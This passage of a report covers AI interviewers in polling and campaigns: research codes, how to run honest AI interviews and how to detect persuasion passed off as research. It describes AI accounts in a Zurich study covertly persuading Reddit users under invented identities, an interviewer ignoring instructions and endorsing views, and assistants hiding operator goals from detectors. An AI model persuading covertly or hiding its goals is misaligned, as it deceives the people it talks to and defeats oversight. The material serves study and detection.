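A campaign chatbot meant to make voters feel heard, like Ace Parsi's, counts as persuasion by most of the measures above because a candidate pays for it, it may contact every voter it can reach, and it usually presents one side.

An interview is not disguised persuasion if its first message makes clear that it comes from a campaign. A campaign that openly asks voters what they think does not break AAPOR's rule against presenting canvassing as research.

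A campaign can fairly claim to be listening through its AI conversations if staff read summaries of them and the candidate sometimes changes a position or answers a common concern. If the software uses the answers only to choose its next argument, the campaign has misled voters about what their answers are for, though not about who is asking. The conversation becomes a disguised AI interview once the campaign leaves out its name and calls the conversation a survey or a listening project. A journalist can therefore start by asking for the exact opening message and one example of something the campaign did because of what voters said.

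### Research that changes opinions

A message test may persuade the people who take it, and a good one should be able to detect when it does. Persuading respondents does not make the test a push poll, but whoever runs it has some responsibility for the effect. If an AI interviewer persuaded 10% of a sample of 1,000, the test would change 100 opinions, which could matter in a town. AAPOR holds message tests to the same ethical standards as other polls, including avoiding false or misleading statements and treating respondents fairly. A sponsor can meet those standards and still learn which arguments work.

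Deliberative polls change opinions on purpose. James Fishkin, a political scientist, developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. A second survey measures what has changed, and average opinion often moves substantially.

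A deliberative poll can change opinions, as a disguised interview can, but its organisers do not choose the direction of the change, and its participants know they have come to learn and argue. An investigator who looked only for a change in opinion would confuse the two. An AI interviewer could inform people in a similar way if it presented several sides and openly said that it would. A sponsor who calls one-sided information "deliberation" should have to show who checked it for balance.

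Programmes that combine research with persuasion are the hardest to classify. In Maine, Lee reasoned that the calls had a significant research purpose and so were not *primarily* meant to change votes. That reasoning is risky for AI interviews, because any sponsor can add a research purpose by saving the transcripts. It is more informative to ask whether the sponsor would still have paid if no opinions had changed, and whether it would have paid without seeing the answers. A sponsor who would have paid in both cases has a real interest in both research and persuasion.

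A sponsor that wants both research and persuasion can usually separate them by conducting neutral interviews with a sample and holding openly persuasive conversations with everyone else. If it insists on combining them and calling the result research, the most likely reason is that the disguise is useful to it. A regulator should then treat the programme as persuasion, even though some of the data may be good.

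### DeliberationBench

These judgments concern a sponsor's conduct, not whether the change in opinion was harmful. A person who learns a relevant fact from an AI may have good reason to change their mind. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to measure the difference between harmful and acceptable influence, using deliberative polls as a standard. They reason that people who disagree about taxes or voting rules may still agree on what a fair discussion looks like. If an AI moves opinions in the same direction as fair discussion does, its influence is more likely to be acceptable.

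The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each of them to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and one of 12 topics. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model and the rest chatted about travel. Everyone rated the related policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with the change in one of four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023.

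About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average changes tended to go in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, a pattern that did not appear among people who talked about travel. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, did not measurably change after the AI chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may be more likely than a person with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear.

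The models in this study acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade, so the result is weak evidence about systems whose operators want a particular outcome. Agreement on direction also doesn't show that the methods were fair, because a sponsor whose position happens to match the result of a deliberative poll could score well while lying to respondents about who was calling and why.

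The data are also limited to the United States, and half the topics concern chatbots themselves. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues on which relevant information had changed since the last poll. They accept that no briefing material is free of bias, and that an AI could sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll did. A regulator looking into a county ballot measure or a contest between two candidates will rarely have a deliberative poll for comparison, and cannot use a pattern across 65 proposals to settle a dispute about a single one.

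The method is more useful to a research firm that wants to check its own AI interviewer before using it. The firm could run the interviewer on topics with recent deliberative polls and look for opinions that shift in the opposite direction from those in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one at a time, with particular concern for any that benefit the company behind the model. In a commissioned survey, the firm should be equally concerned about differences that benefit the client.

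## Running an AI interview under the research codes

A research firm that wants its AI interviewer to measure opinions without changing them can start with its profession's codes of conduct. Professional bodies have revised three of the four main codes since mid-2025, and all three now include rules on AI. They set out an honest interviewer's duties to the respondent fairly clearly, but give less guidance on what to do when an AI interviewer doesn't follow its instructions, as sometimes happens.

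### What the codes require

AAPOR last revised *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June 2026, and every member signs it, according to AAPOR's *Who We Are*. The Insights Association requires its members to follow its *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026), last updated in September. The International Chamber of Commerce and Esomar, a worldwide association of researchers, publish a joint international code, ICC/Esomar (2025), which more than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise. Britain's Market Research Society (MRS) adopted its first code in 1954, and the current edition is its *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023).

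All four codes rule out persuasion disguised as research. MRS calls political lobbying under the guise of research "plugging" and lists it beside sugging and frugging. AAPOR's *Condemned Survey Practices* also rejects using contact with participants to generate sales leads. The political equivalent is giving canvassers a list of persuadable voters compiled from a supposed survey.

The Insights Association and ICC/Esomar define "non-research activity" as taking direct action toward a person whose data a researcher has collected or analysed, with the intent to change that person's attitudes, opinions or actions. This closely fits an AI interview that persuades while posing as research. Because the definition depends on intent, such an interview is still non-research activity even if the sponsor tabulates the answers.

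The ICC/Esomar code allows non-research activity if researchers tell people about it before collecting any data, get separate consent for it and keep it clearly distinct from the research. A firm could interview voters and later send them a campaign message if they had agreed to both. An interviewer that slips arguments in between its questions could not keep the persuasion clearly distinct from the research.

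| Code | Research and persuasion | Who is asking | AI interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPOR | No campaigning under the guise of research | No false claims about the sponsor, but the interviewer may decline to name it | Published methods must include the instructions given to chatbots and any human checks |
| Insights Association | Always kept distinct | Researchers identify themselves promptly | Notice at the start if a chatbot or avatar could pass for a person; human oversight |
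| ICC/Esomar | Separate consent for any non-research use | Researchers identify themselves promptly and are easy to verify | Notice at the start of any "synthetic persona" |
| MRS | No lobbying under the guise of research | Organisation, purpose and likely length given before the interview | Separate guidance |

The rules on AI leave some gaps. AAPOR requires researchers to disclose AI interviewing when they report results and to answer participants' questions truthfully, but its code does not explicitly require an AI interviewer to identify itself as one. ICC/Esomar defines a synthetic persona as a digital representation of a person, generated to mimic real people or groups. Read strictly, that definition might exclude an AI voice with no invented name or background, although researchers are supposed to follow the code's spirit as well as its wording.

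AAPOR's most useful rule for an investigator requires researchers to disclose the AI interviewer's written instructions when they release results to the public or to a client. But if a campaign keeps the results to itself, the public never sees the instructions.

Consent rules also limit what a sponsor can do. The Insights Association defines consent as voluntary agreement based on clear information about the nature and purpose of the data collection, so a person who agrees to a survey has not consented to being persuaded. Under the MRS code, a firm must name the client during the interview if the client wants personal data from the interview, so a campaign that wants to identify wavering voters cannot stay anonymous.

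The rules on harm are less helpful. ICC/Esomar and the Insights Association define harm as injury, financial loss, damage to reputation, excessive intrusion into private life and the like, and neither mentions a changed opinion. A respondent who switched candidates because of a false claim would have a stronger complaint about deception than about harm. MRS comes closer by requiring its members to take reasonable action to ensure that participants "are not led toward a particular point of view". Its *Using Research Techniques for Non-Research Purposes* (2024), which is binding on members, adds that the purpose of research is not to influence the opinions of anyone taking part.

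The codes change more slowly than AI. AAPOR reviews its code every five years, according to its *Your Vote Matters* (2026). MRS reviews its code every three years, and its *Research Policy & Standards Webinar* (2026) announced a plan to begin consulting members on the next edition in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Whom the codes bind and how they are enforced

None of these codes binds a campaign that belongs to no association, since an association can't expel a non-member. AAPOR still expects every survey researcher to follow its code, and ICC/Esomar says its code applies to everyone involved in research, including people who use self-service platforms.

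The codes can still constrain a campaign through the firm it hires. The ICC/Esomar code requires researchers to ensure that clients and subcontractors agree to comply, and encourages them to put this in the contract. MRS holds its accredited companies responsible for everyone they employ or engage, including non-members. An official who receives a complaint should therefore find out which firm ran the interviews and which associations it belongs to.

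AI weakens this route because a campaign can now interview thousands of people without a research firm or call centre, using software like the code that Geiecke and Jaravel published.

The Insights Association sets out the most detailed penalties. Its standards committee can issue an unpublished warning or a published reprimand, suspend members for at least a year, or expel them for at least two years. Anyone affected by a suspected violation can complain, and the committee can also open a case itself or refer suspected crimes to the authorities. MRS can withdraw membership or take other disciplinary action. Under the ICC/Esomar code, penalties are left to the associations that enforce it, but refusing to cooperate with an investigation is itself a breach.

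Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the associations punish anyone. The Insights Association keeps its deliberations confidential, so a committee that issues many private warnings looks the same from outside as one that does nothing.

AAPOR has occasionally criticised researchers and polling firms publicly. In April 1997, after a 14-month investigation, it announced that the Republican pollster Frank Luntz had violated its code by repeatedly refusing to disclose essential facts about his research. Luntz was not a member, so publicity was the only penalty. In 2009 AAPOR criticised the epidemiologist Gilbert Burnham and the polling firm Strategic Vision, again for refusing to disclose their methods. None of these cases concerned persuasion disguised as a survey.

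Membership is therefore modest evidence of good conduct. People can complain to the membership body, and the firm could lose its standing there. A regulator shouldn't treat membership as proof that anyone has checked the interviews.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

University researchers usually answer to an ethics committee, either alongside or instead of a professional association. A Swiss experiment shows how ethics review can fail.

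Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-controlled accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had not asked its users or moderators for consent. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April 2025.

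Some of the accounts claimed identities that made their arguments more credible. One posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers used a second AI model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the first model's argument could be tailored to that user. The researchers' instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

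In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Tailored comments succeeded about 18% of the time and untailored ones about 17%, which fits the evidence from surveys that tailoring adds little. The comparison with humans is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to read human or AI replies. People also visit this forum to have their views challenged, so the rates are a poor guide to how persuasive an AI could be in a telephone survey.

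The university's ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024 and told the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched from general arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

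The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could already do. They also said that a person had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first told the moderators that the project had produced important insights and carried minimal risk.

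The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation and pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on posts from the same forum without sending the replies to real users. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, described the experiment as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them.

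The argument that consent would have ruined the study has some merit, since people may behave differently if they know an AI will try to persuade them. But researchers can ask people to take part in an experiment without telling them its details, as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week test of secret AI persuasion. Such an experiment is less realistic than one on Reddit, but it lets people refuse.

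The Zurich accounts persuaded people covertly, though they posed as ordinary users and so were not disguised AI interviews. The people running them had a real research purpose, an ethics review and a human reader for every message. The reader was looking for harmful comments and let the invented identities through, so a firm that relies on human review has to decide in advance what its reviewers should reject.

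### How AI interviewers behave in practice

No published study appears to have measured how often AI interviewers ask leading follow-up questions. The trials so far have mostly measured whether the technology works and whether people finish the interviews and like them. A few of their results are still relevant to steering.

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of an AI interviewer's behaviour. A voice system based on GPT-4o interviewed 15 people, almost all undergraduates, about using AI tools, and the researchers classified each of its 428 turns. Its instructions were to ask one question at a time, but it asked two or more in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question, and participants often answered only the first. It also rarely asked for more detail, although the chance to do so is the main reason for using a conversation instead of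 a form.

The system also endorsed participants' opinions. When a student suggested that companies might use AI simulations to train new employees, the interviewer called these great examples, then added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy in some fields. Praising effort is normal in a good interview, but the second remark gave the student an argument in favor of AI. Zhang, Kim and colleagues did not count such remarks. One participant felt that the system had "spun its own, I guess, bias", but nobody described the endorsements as disruptive.

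These numbers come from one older model given short, simple instructions, and the researchers warn against treating them as permanent. The failure to follow an explicit instruction is more worrying than the exact rate. If a system asks several questions at once after being told not to, its operator cannot assume it will follow an instruction to stay neutral any better.

The other problems in those sessions were technical. The system interrupted people, paused so long that they wondered whether it was still there, and in one session ended the interview while the participant was still talking.

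*AI Conversational Interviewing* reports a larger study with more reassuring results. An AI system interviewed people in Germany about migration, a subject on which a slanted interviewer should annoy some respondents. Its much longer instructions told it to take no position and not to steer people toward an answer. Average ratings for impartiality were above the midpoint of the scale, as the researchers had predicted in a published plan. Fewer than 1% of respondents flagged anything offensive or inappropriate.

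Those ratings may be too favourable. The researchers assigned 1,039 people to an interview but analysed only 571. Some people dropped out, and the researchers could not match about a quarter of the interviews to survey answers. Those who dropped out may have included people who found the interviewer biased. Respondents' impressions are also a poor guide to slant.

The same researchers found that upgrading the model can make an AI interviewer worse. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before their fieldwork, they tried it with the instructions they had written for GPT-4o. The interviews lost focus and had so many follow-up questions that they became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. A firm's tests therefore apply only to the model it tested.

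A fixed questionnaire leaves an AI less room to steer. In the American panel test, Leybzon and colleagues had their system read each question exactly as written, in two rounds of calls. In the first round, the system stuttered, misheard people and sometimes fell silent while each side waited for the other to speak. Only 32% of those who got past the introduction finished. After the team fixed these faults, 73% finished in the second round. Among those who received the full 123 questions instead of a 46-question version, 57% finished. The questions and calling days also changed between rounds, so the fixes may not explain the whole improvement.

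Mishearing matters more when the AI writes its own follow-ups. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites an average word error rate of about 10.9% for live transcription, roughly twice the rate for the best systems working from a recording. An interviewer that mishears "I don't support it" as "I do support it" may ask the respondent to defend a position they don't hold, which could feel like pressure even though it is an accident.

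Before Gallup uses AI telephone interviewers more widely, Marlar and Leon want to establish that the calls are legal in each country, that speech recognition works across accents and poor connections, and that people who refuse an AI interview do not differ too much from those who accept. They expect that a firm in the United States may have to call only people who have already consented, or have a human begin the call and hand it to the AI. They also note that an AI, like a human interviewer, may treat two identical answers differently. A firm should therefore worry less about an occasional odd follow-up than about a pattern that favours one side.

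### A procedure for an honest AI interview

The codes and these trials suggest six steps, which a firm can follow without waiting for better technology.

Before any interviews take place, the firm should state their purpose in a dated document. The document should also name the client, the decision that depends on the answers, the number of interviews and the people who will receive the data, and the client should sign it. No target, bonus or performance measure should depend on respondents changing their minds. If someone later accuses the firm of running a disguised campaign, this document will be more convincing than an explanation written after the complaint.

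The second step is to limit what the interviewer may assert. In an ordinary opinion survey, it needs to state only who is calling, what the interview is about, how long it will take and how the firm will use the answers. In a message test, staff should write and check each claim in advance, and the AI should read it word for word without adding reasons or examples. The AI may thank respondents for a detailed answer but should not tell them they are right.

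Written instructions alone do not reliably control an AI interviewer, so a separate program should check each question before the respondent hears it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues suggest this for follow-up questions, and a firm could also use it to catch unapproved claims. But the check takes time, and long pauses were among the faults that confused participants in their study. For a telephone survey on a contested subject, a firm may do better to fix all the questions and use the AI only to clarify answers.

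Third, the firm should test the interviewer on people with opposed views. Testers can begin by giving opposite answers, with one supporting a zoning measure because it would lower rents and another opposing it because it would bring traffic. If the interviewer accepts the first reason but asks the second tester to reconsider, it is slanted. In a similar test by the German team, research assistants played difficult respondents and recorded the system's mistakes on a checklist. The firm should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

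Testers who play a role cannot show whether the interview changes real people's opinions. To find out, the firm needs a pilot with a randomly chosen comparison group that it does not interview. With 500 people in each group, the pilot could reliably detect only a shift of about nine percentage points or more. A small pilot that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the interview doesn't change opinions, so a firm planning tens of thousands of interviews should keep a comparison group throughout the project.

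The fourth step is to keep records, including every version of the instructions with its dates, the exact model and settings, any training meant to change the model's behaviour, and the transcripts. Audio lets a reviewer tell whether the AI misheard someone, but it identifies people more easily than text. ICC/Esomar requires researchers to keep personal data no longer than necessary and then delete or anonymise it. A reasonable compromise is to delete the audio once the checks are complete, keep transcripts without names for a stated period, and keep the instructions permanently, since they need not contain personal data.

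Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, recommend that the records also state who is responsible for what. One of the 17 interviewers they studied would accept blame for errors by an AI built specifically for interviews, but considered errors by a general-purpose model normal. A false claim can mislead a respondent whichever kind of model makes it, so the firm should name one person who answers for the AI interviewer's behaviour and has the authority to stop it.

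Fifth, the interviewer should say at the start that it is an AI, name the research firm, and explain the subject, the likely length and any recording. If naming the sponsor then would bias the answers, the interviewer can say so and name the sponsor at the end. At the end, it should also tell people who heard one-sided or hypothetical claims that these were part of a test, and which of them were not established facts. It should give respondents a contact address and a way to withdraw their answers.

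Finally, outsiders should check the work. Certification under ISO 20252, an international standard for market, opinion and social research, already provides one form of checking. According to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*, the 2026 edition covers AI and automation, and independent certifiers have approved more than 400 agencies worldwide. Certification can show that a firm has sound procedures, but an auditor who never reads a transcript will not discover that the interviewer is biased toward one side.

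An outside reviewer could choose 300 of the interviewer's turns at random, each from a different conversation, and check them for leading questions and unapproved claims. If the reviewer finds none, the true rate of such turns is probably below 1%. But the interviews by Zhang, Kim and colleagues averaged about 28 turns, and even at a rate of 1%, roughly a quarter of interviews that long would contain at least one such turn. If the interviews concern a close local vote, the reviewer should read more than 300 turns.

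Who reviews the transcripts matters as much as how many are reviewed. The ICC/Esomar code allows clients to arrange independent checks on the data, but the client of a political survey often stands to gain from a slant. The firm should instead give the same anonymous transcripts to two readers who support opposite sides, and ask each to mark every turn that seems to favour the other side.

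## Detecting a disguised interview

Two readers with opposed views can check an interviewer for slant if the firm gives them its transcripts. An investigator outside the firm usually starts with much less, perhaps one recording from a voter who found a survey odd. The investigator can establish more if they can get other transcripts, take the interview themselves, question other respondents, or see telephone and AI companies' records.

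### Starting from one recording

An investigator with a single recording should try to identify the caller. The call or text message usually gives a phone number, a web address or the name of a firm. The investigator can look for the firm in company registers and research associations' membership lists, and look up the web address's registration date. They can also ask the firm who its client is, where it got the phone numbers and how many interviews it plans.

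Checks like these kept the fake polls from Median Strategies out of the main polling databases in August 2026. Peoples and colleagues report that the firm's website was just over a week old and that nobody could say who was behind it. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, which both collect polls, asked the firm for more information, got no reply and left its polls out. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, had also noticed that the firm's description of its Wisconsin poll did not name the source of its voter list or the vendor that had supposedly done part of the work.

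A better-prepared sponsor could pass these checks. Radcliffe said there was "a universe where they could have come up with plausible answers". The sponsor of a disguised AI interview would find that easier than Median Strategies did, because it would have real conversations and results to show. It could also hire an established firm. Failing the checks does not prove persuasion, since some honest firms are new and many pollsters withhold the client's name.

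The phone number is weak evidence too. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, explain that callers can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen. American phone companies use digital certificates to prevent this, but the certificates cannot fully authenticate calls from abroad or calls that pass through older circuits. Before publicly accusing the firm that owns a number, an official should therefore ask the firm whether it made the call.

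The conversation is usually more informative than the caller's identity, because an interviewer that argues with the respondent fails the revised test whoever is calling. A recording without any arguing is much weaker evidence that the survey is genuine, because an AI interviewer can treat each person differently and the sponsor may not have wanted to persuade this respondent.

### Why a synthetic voice reveals little about purpose

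People can take a while to notice that they are talking to an AI. *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, describes a sales call from "Daniel" to a Brisbane radio host, who took several minutes to realise that Daniel was not a person. By the host's account, the system did not at first disclose that it was an AI or that it was recording the call. Asking the system directly whether it is an AI may not help. Jean Burgess, a professor at the centre, points out that an operator can instruct such a system to stay in role and steer the conversation back to the sale.

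Software may be better than a busy listener at recognizing an AI voice. Altwlkany and colleagues describe a detector that uses echoes on the line and the timing of breaths to tell artificial speech from human speech. Such tools can help enforce a rule that AI callers must identify themselves. But even a perfect detector could not separate research from persuasion, because honest researchers also use synthetic voices, as in the studies that *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* reviewed, and traditional push polls used human callers. Voice detection also does not work for interviews by text.

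### Measuring many transcripts

A regulator who can demand transcripts should draw a random sample, remove anything that identifies the sponsor, and have two people classify each of the interviewer's turns.

| Measure | How to count it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns that assert something | Turns that state a claim about the candidate or issue, true or false | Persuasion through the choice of questions |
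| Rate of leading questions | Questions that suggest an answer or contain a claim, including "what if" questions | Neutral questions that dwell on one side's best subject |
| Difference in pushback | How often the interviewer challenges supporters, compared with opponents | An interviewer that gives everyone the same one-sided claims |

The count should include true claims, because accurate facts can also persuade people, but not statements about the survey itself, such as how long it will take.

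The difference in pushback is the hardest of the three for an honest firm to explain. Suppose readers find 200 turns in which respondents supported a zoning measure and 200 in which they opposed it. If the interviewer challenged 5% of the supporting answers and 40% of the opposing ones, the gap is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points, which is too large to be due to chance. The gap may still have an innocent explanation, such as opponents giving vaguer answers that needed more follow-up, so readers should separate requests for detail from attempts to change the answer.

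Investigators should compare the results of a suspected interview with those of honest AI interviews on the same subject, since AI interviewers behave differently from human ones. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (*Can AI interview?*, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or an AI. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65% more text from each student. A large number of questions is therefore no reason for suspicion.

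The main weakness of these measures is that the sponsor may control the transcripts, and could hand over only the neutral ones or edit them. The regulator can compare the number of transcripts with the phone company's record of calls, and check a few transcripts against respondents' own recordings.

### Sending in test respondents

An investigator who cannot get transcripts may be able to create some by taking the interview. In an audit of this kind, the test respondents are people or programs that differ only in the opinion they express. A careful firm runs the same test on its own interviewer.

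*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides a good template, although it covers general-purpose assistants. Scripted users revealed a political view over seven messages, asked a test question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Others revealed no view, which gave a baseline. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and political view, or 7,500 in all. Two AI models scored the answers from 0 to 10, and a human coder checked 700 of the scores. The human scores were within one point of the models' scores 78% of the time.

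The audit found, for example, that Claude took a position on abortion for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Timoneda points out that a user who gets a refusal can't know that someone else got an answer. Similarly, being challenged in a disguised interview seems ordinary unless the respondent knows that people with the opposite view were not challenged.

To audit a suspect survey, testers would support the measure in some conversations and oppose it in others, giving equally long and polite answers with matching reasons. They would then count how often the interviewer accepted each side's answers, challenged them or added a claim. About 20 conversations on each side are enough to detect a difference as large as 5% versus 40%, but distinguishing 20% from 30% takes about 290 on each side.

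A difference in treatment does not prove that the sponsor asked for it, because models can favor one option without being told to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with customer-service assistants in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They recorded which of two options, such as a refund or an airline voucher, each model recommended without instructions, then told the model to get the customer to choose the other one. Nine freely available models steered customers toward the other option in 13.9% of replies without the instruction and 54.1% with it. An auditor who knows which model a survey uses should run the same test on it with neutral instructions, and count only the slant beyond that baseline as evidence against the operator.

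Audits also have practical problems. A telephone campaign may call only people on its list, so the testers never get an interview. The operator may change the model or its instructions halfway through, and a new version can behave differently. Timoneda compared two versions of xAI's Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion. If the survey turns out to be honest, the testers will have put false answers into its data, so the auditor should tell the firm afterwards which responses to delete.

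### How accurate automated detectors are

Investigators can't read a hundred thousand transcripts, so they will want software to sort them. No published detector appears to have been built for disguised interviews. The closest ones detect persuasion or manipulation in other kinds of dialogue, and their accuracy depends heavily on the task.

Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish exploiting a customer's distress or money worries from only arguing for an option on its merits. They also tested whether a detector could identify when an assistant's push came from the operator's instructions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) used a language model to classify changes of opinion and persuasion strategies in conversations between people and AI. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) asked GPT-4o to name the types of manipulation in group conversations. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used probes, which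 are simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect when someone in a conversation had been persuaded.

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Separate exploitation from ordinary sales talk | 83% accurate with training, at most 62% without |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tell whether the operator ordered a push, when the assistant hides its goal | Close to guessing; much better after training on hidden goals |
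| *Beyond One-Way Influence* | Classify changes of opinion | 90% accurate |
| *Beyond One-Way Influence* | Name persuasion strategies | 100 correct labels, 67 false ones, 6 missed |
| *How Do LLMs Persuade?* | Spot a persuaded person | 91% accurate by turn, 95% by conversation |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Name types of manipulation | 42% accurate at best |

The highest scores are for detecting that a person's opinion changed, not that someone tried to change it. The 95% score also comes from a single dataset in which most conversations ended in persuasion, so a detector that labeled every conversation "persuaded" would have scored well.

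Detectors did worst on assistants that hid their goals, the closest parallel to a disguised interview. People were not clearly better. Two human readers judged 50 replies from assistants told to hide their goal, and correctly said whether there was a goal 56% and 66% of the time. Detectors trained on open sales talk also failed completely when the assistant hid its goal by giving only plain facts. That is worrying for elections, since supplying facts is one of the most effective ways for an AI to persuade.

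But an investigator of a political survey often has an advantage over these detectors, because most political disputes have only two or three sides to check for. Jiang and colleagues also had two AI models label whether each reply steered the customer toward a particular option, and told them which option to look for. When both models agreed, their label matched the human readers' shared judgment 96% of the time. An investigator can therefore measure slant without guessing what the sponsor intended, by having the software check each turn for bias toward one side at a time and then comparing the totals.

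All of these results may be weaker on unfamiliar material. Jiang and colleagues' detectors became less accurate when customers disclosed a kind of vulnerability that was missing from the training data. The study's conversations also consisted of one message and one reply, whereas an interview can build an argument over dozens of turns.

### The problem of false alarms

Even a detector that is usually right can raise mostly false alarms if disguised interviews are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 AI surveys is disguised, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of honest surveys. Out of 10,000 surveys, it flags 90 of the 100 disguised ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

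| Share of surveys that are disguised | Honest surveys wrongly flagged | Correct alarms per 10,000 surveys | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Nobody knows the true share of disguised interviews. Since no mass campaign of disguised AI interviews is publicly known, even 1 in 100 may be too high. The assumed false alarm rate of 5% may also be too low. *MentalManip* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on 899 harmless dialogues, and the model wrongly labelled about 35% of them manipulative. Two smaller models flagged nearly all of them.

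A platform that automatically blocked every flagged survey would therefore mostly punish honest researchers. It would be more sensible to use the alarms to choose which surveys a person examines. Reading samples from 585 surveys is a lot of work, but much less than reading samples from 10,000. An investigator can raise the share of correct alarms by running the detector only on surveys that have drawn complaints, as the last row of the table suggests.

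False alarms matter less when the detector examines many turns from one survey. Suppose it flags 5% of neutral turns and 90% of persuasive ones. It would then flag about 5% of the interviewer's turns in an honest survey and 22% in a survey where a fifth of them were persuasive. With a thousand turns, that difference would be far too large to be chance. This works only if the errors are random. A detector that mistakes every question about crime for persuasion would flag all of those questions in an honest survey too, which is another reason to compare the survey with honest interviews on the same subject.

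### Comparing respondents with people nobody called

An investigator with access to respondents can measure whether the interviews changed their opinions. The best comparison is with people the operator randomly left uncontacted. An operator that called a voter list in random order and stopped partway through has created such a group by accident, because the remaining voters are comparable with those it called. A regulator or platform that discovers a campaign while it is running could require the operator to skip a random part of its list.

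The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. If half of voters support a measure, an investigator needs about 4,360 people in each group to answer the later survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point shift (80% power). A ten-point shift requires only about 390 per group. If one in ten people invited answers, the investigator has to invite ten times these numbers.

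A harder problem is that a fair comparison has to include everyone the operator tried to call and everyone it skipped, though most people on the list never had the conversation. If 9% of the people called completed an interview, a ten-point effect among them becomes a 0.9-point difference between the groups. Detecting that difference would take about 48,000 people in each group, which is impossible in a town and expensive in a state. If the operator randomly gave respondents different claims, comparing the people who heard one claim with those who heard another costs much less.

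The comparison measures the harm, but evidence of the operator's intent has to come from the instructions or transcripts. An honest interviewer can produce a clear difference by steering people accidentally, and a sponsor who finds no difference may still have tried to persuade people and failed.

### Decoy phone lines

The methods described so far depend on somebody already suspecting a survey. Decoy phone lines can find campaigns that nobody has reported. These numbers have no real users, so almost any call to them is unwanted. Altwlkany and colleagues ran more than 100,000 of them in many countries between June 2025 and February 2026, with some interruptions, and logged 8.7 million calls. The earlier *Diving into Robocall Content with SnorCall* sorted 232,723 recorded calls by topic and tracked the rise and fall of election calls.

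Decoy lines work well for linking phone numbers that belong to the same campaign. Altwlkany and colleagues grouped callers that had rung the same decoy within 24 hours of each other. Although they used only call times and targets to form the groups, callers in the same group delivered noticeably more similar messages than callers in different groups. A regulator could use this method to estimate the size of a campaign that spreads its calls over many numbers. The researchers labelled one set of 40 transcripts from outside the United States as political spam. Its most common words included "mayor", "performance" and "opinion", which could come from a push poll or an ordinary survey.

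The lines mostly fail to capture conversations. Only about a quarter of the recorded American calls contained any speech. When the researchers switched from rejecting calls to answering them with a recorded warning, the number of calls sometimes fell to a tenth of its previous level. They suspect that callers' software detects an answering machine and then avoids the number.

Little can be learned about a call's purpose if nobody responds to the caller, as recordings published by the call-blocking company Nomorobo (2026) show. In one from June 2026, the caller asks to put "a few quick survey questions" about the November election, gets no answer and hangs up. In another, from May, a "national public opinion research firm" that gives no name asks people to press a key to say how likely they are to vote. Nomorobo labels both calls political research, but the recordings end too soon to confirm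 or contradict the label. A disguised AI interview might open the same way and begin to persuade five minutes later.

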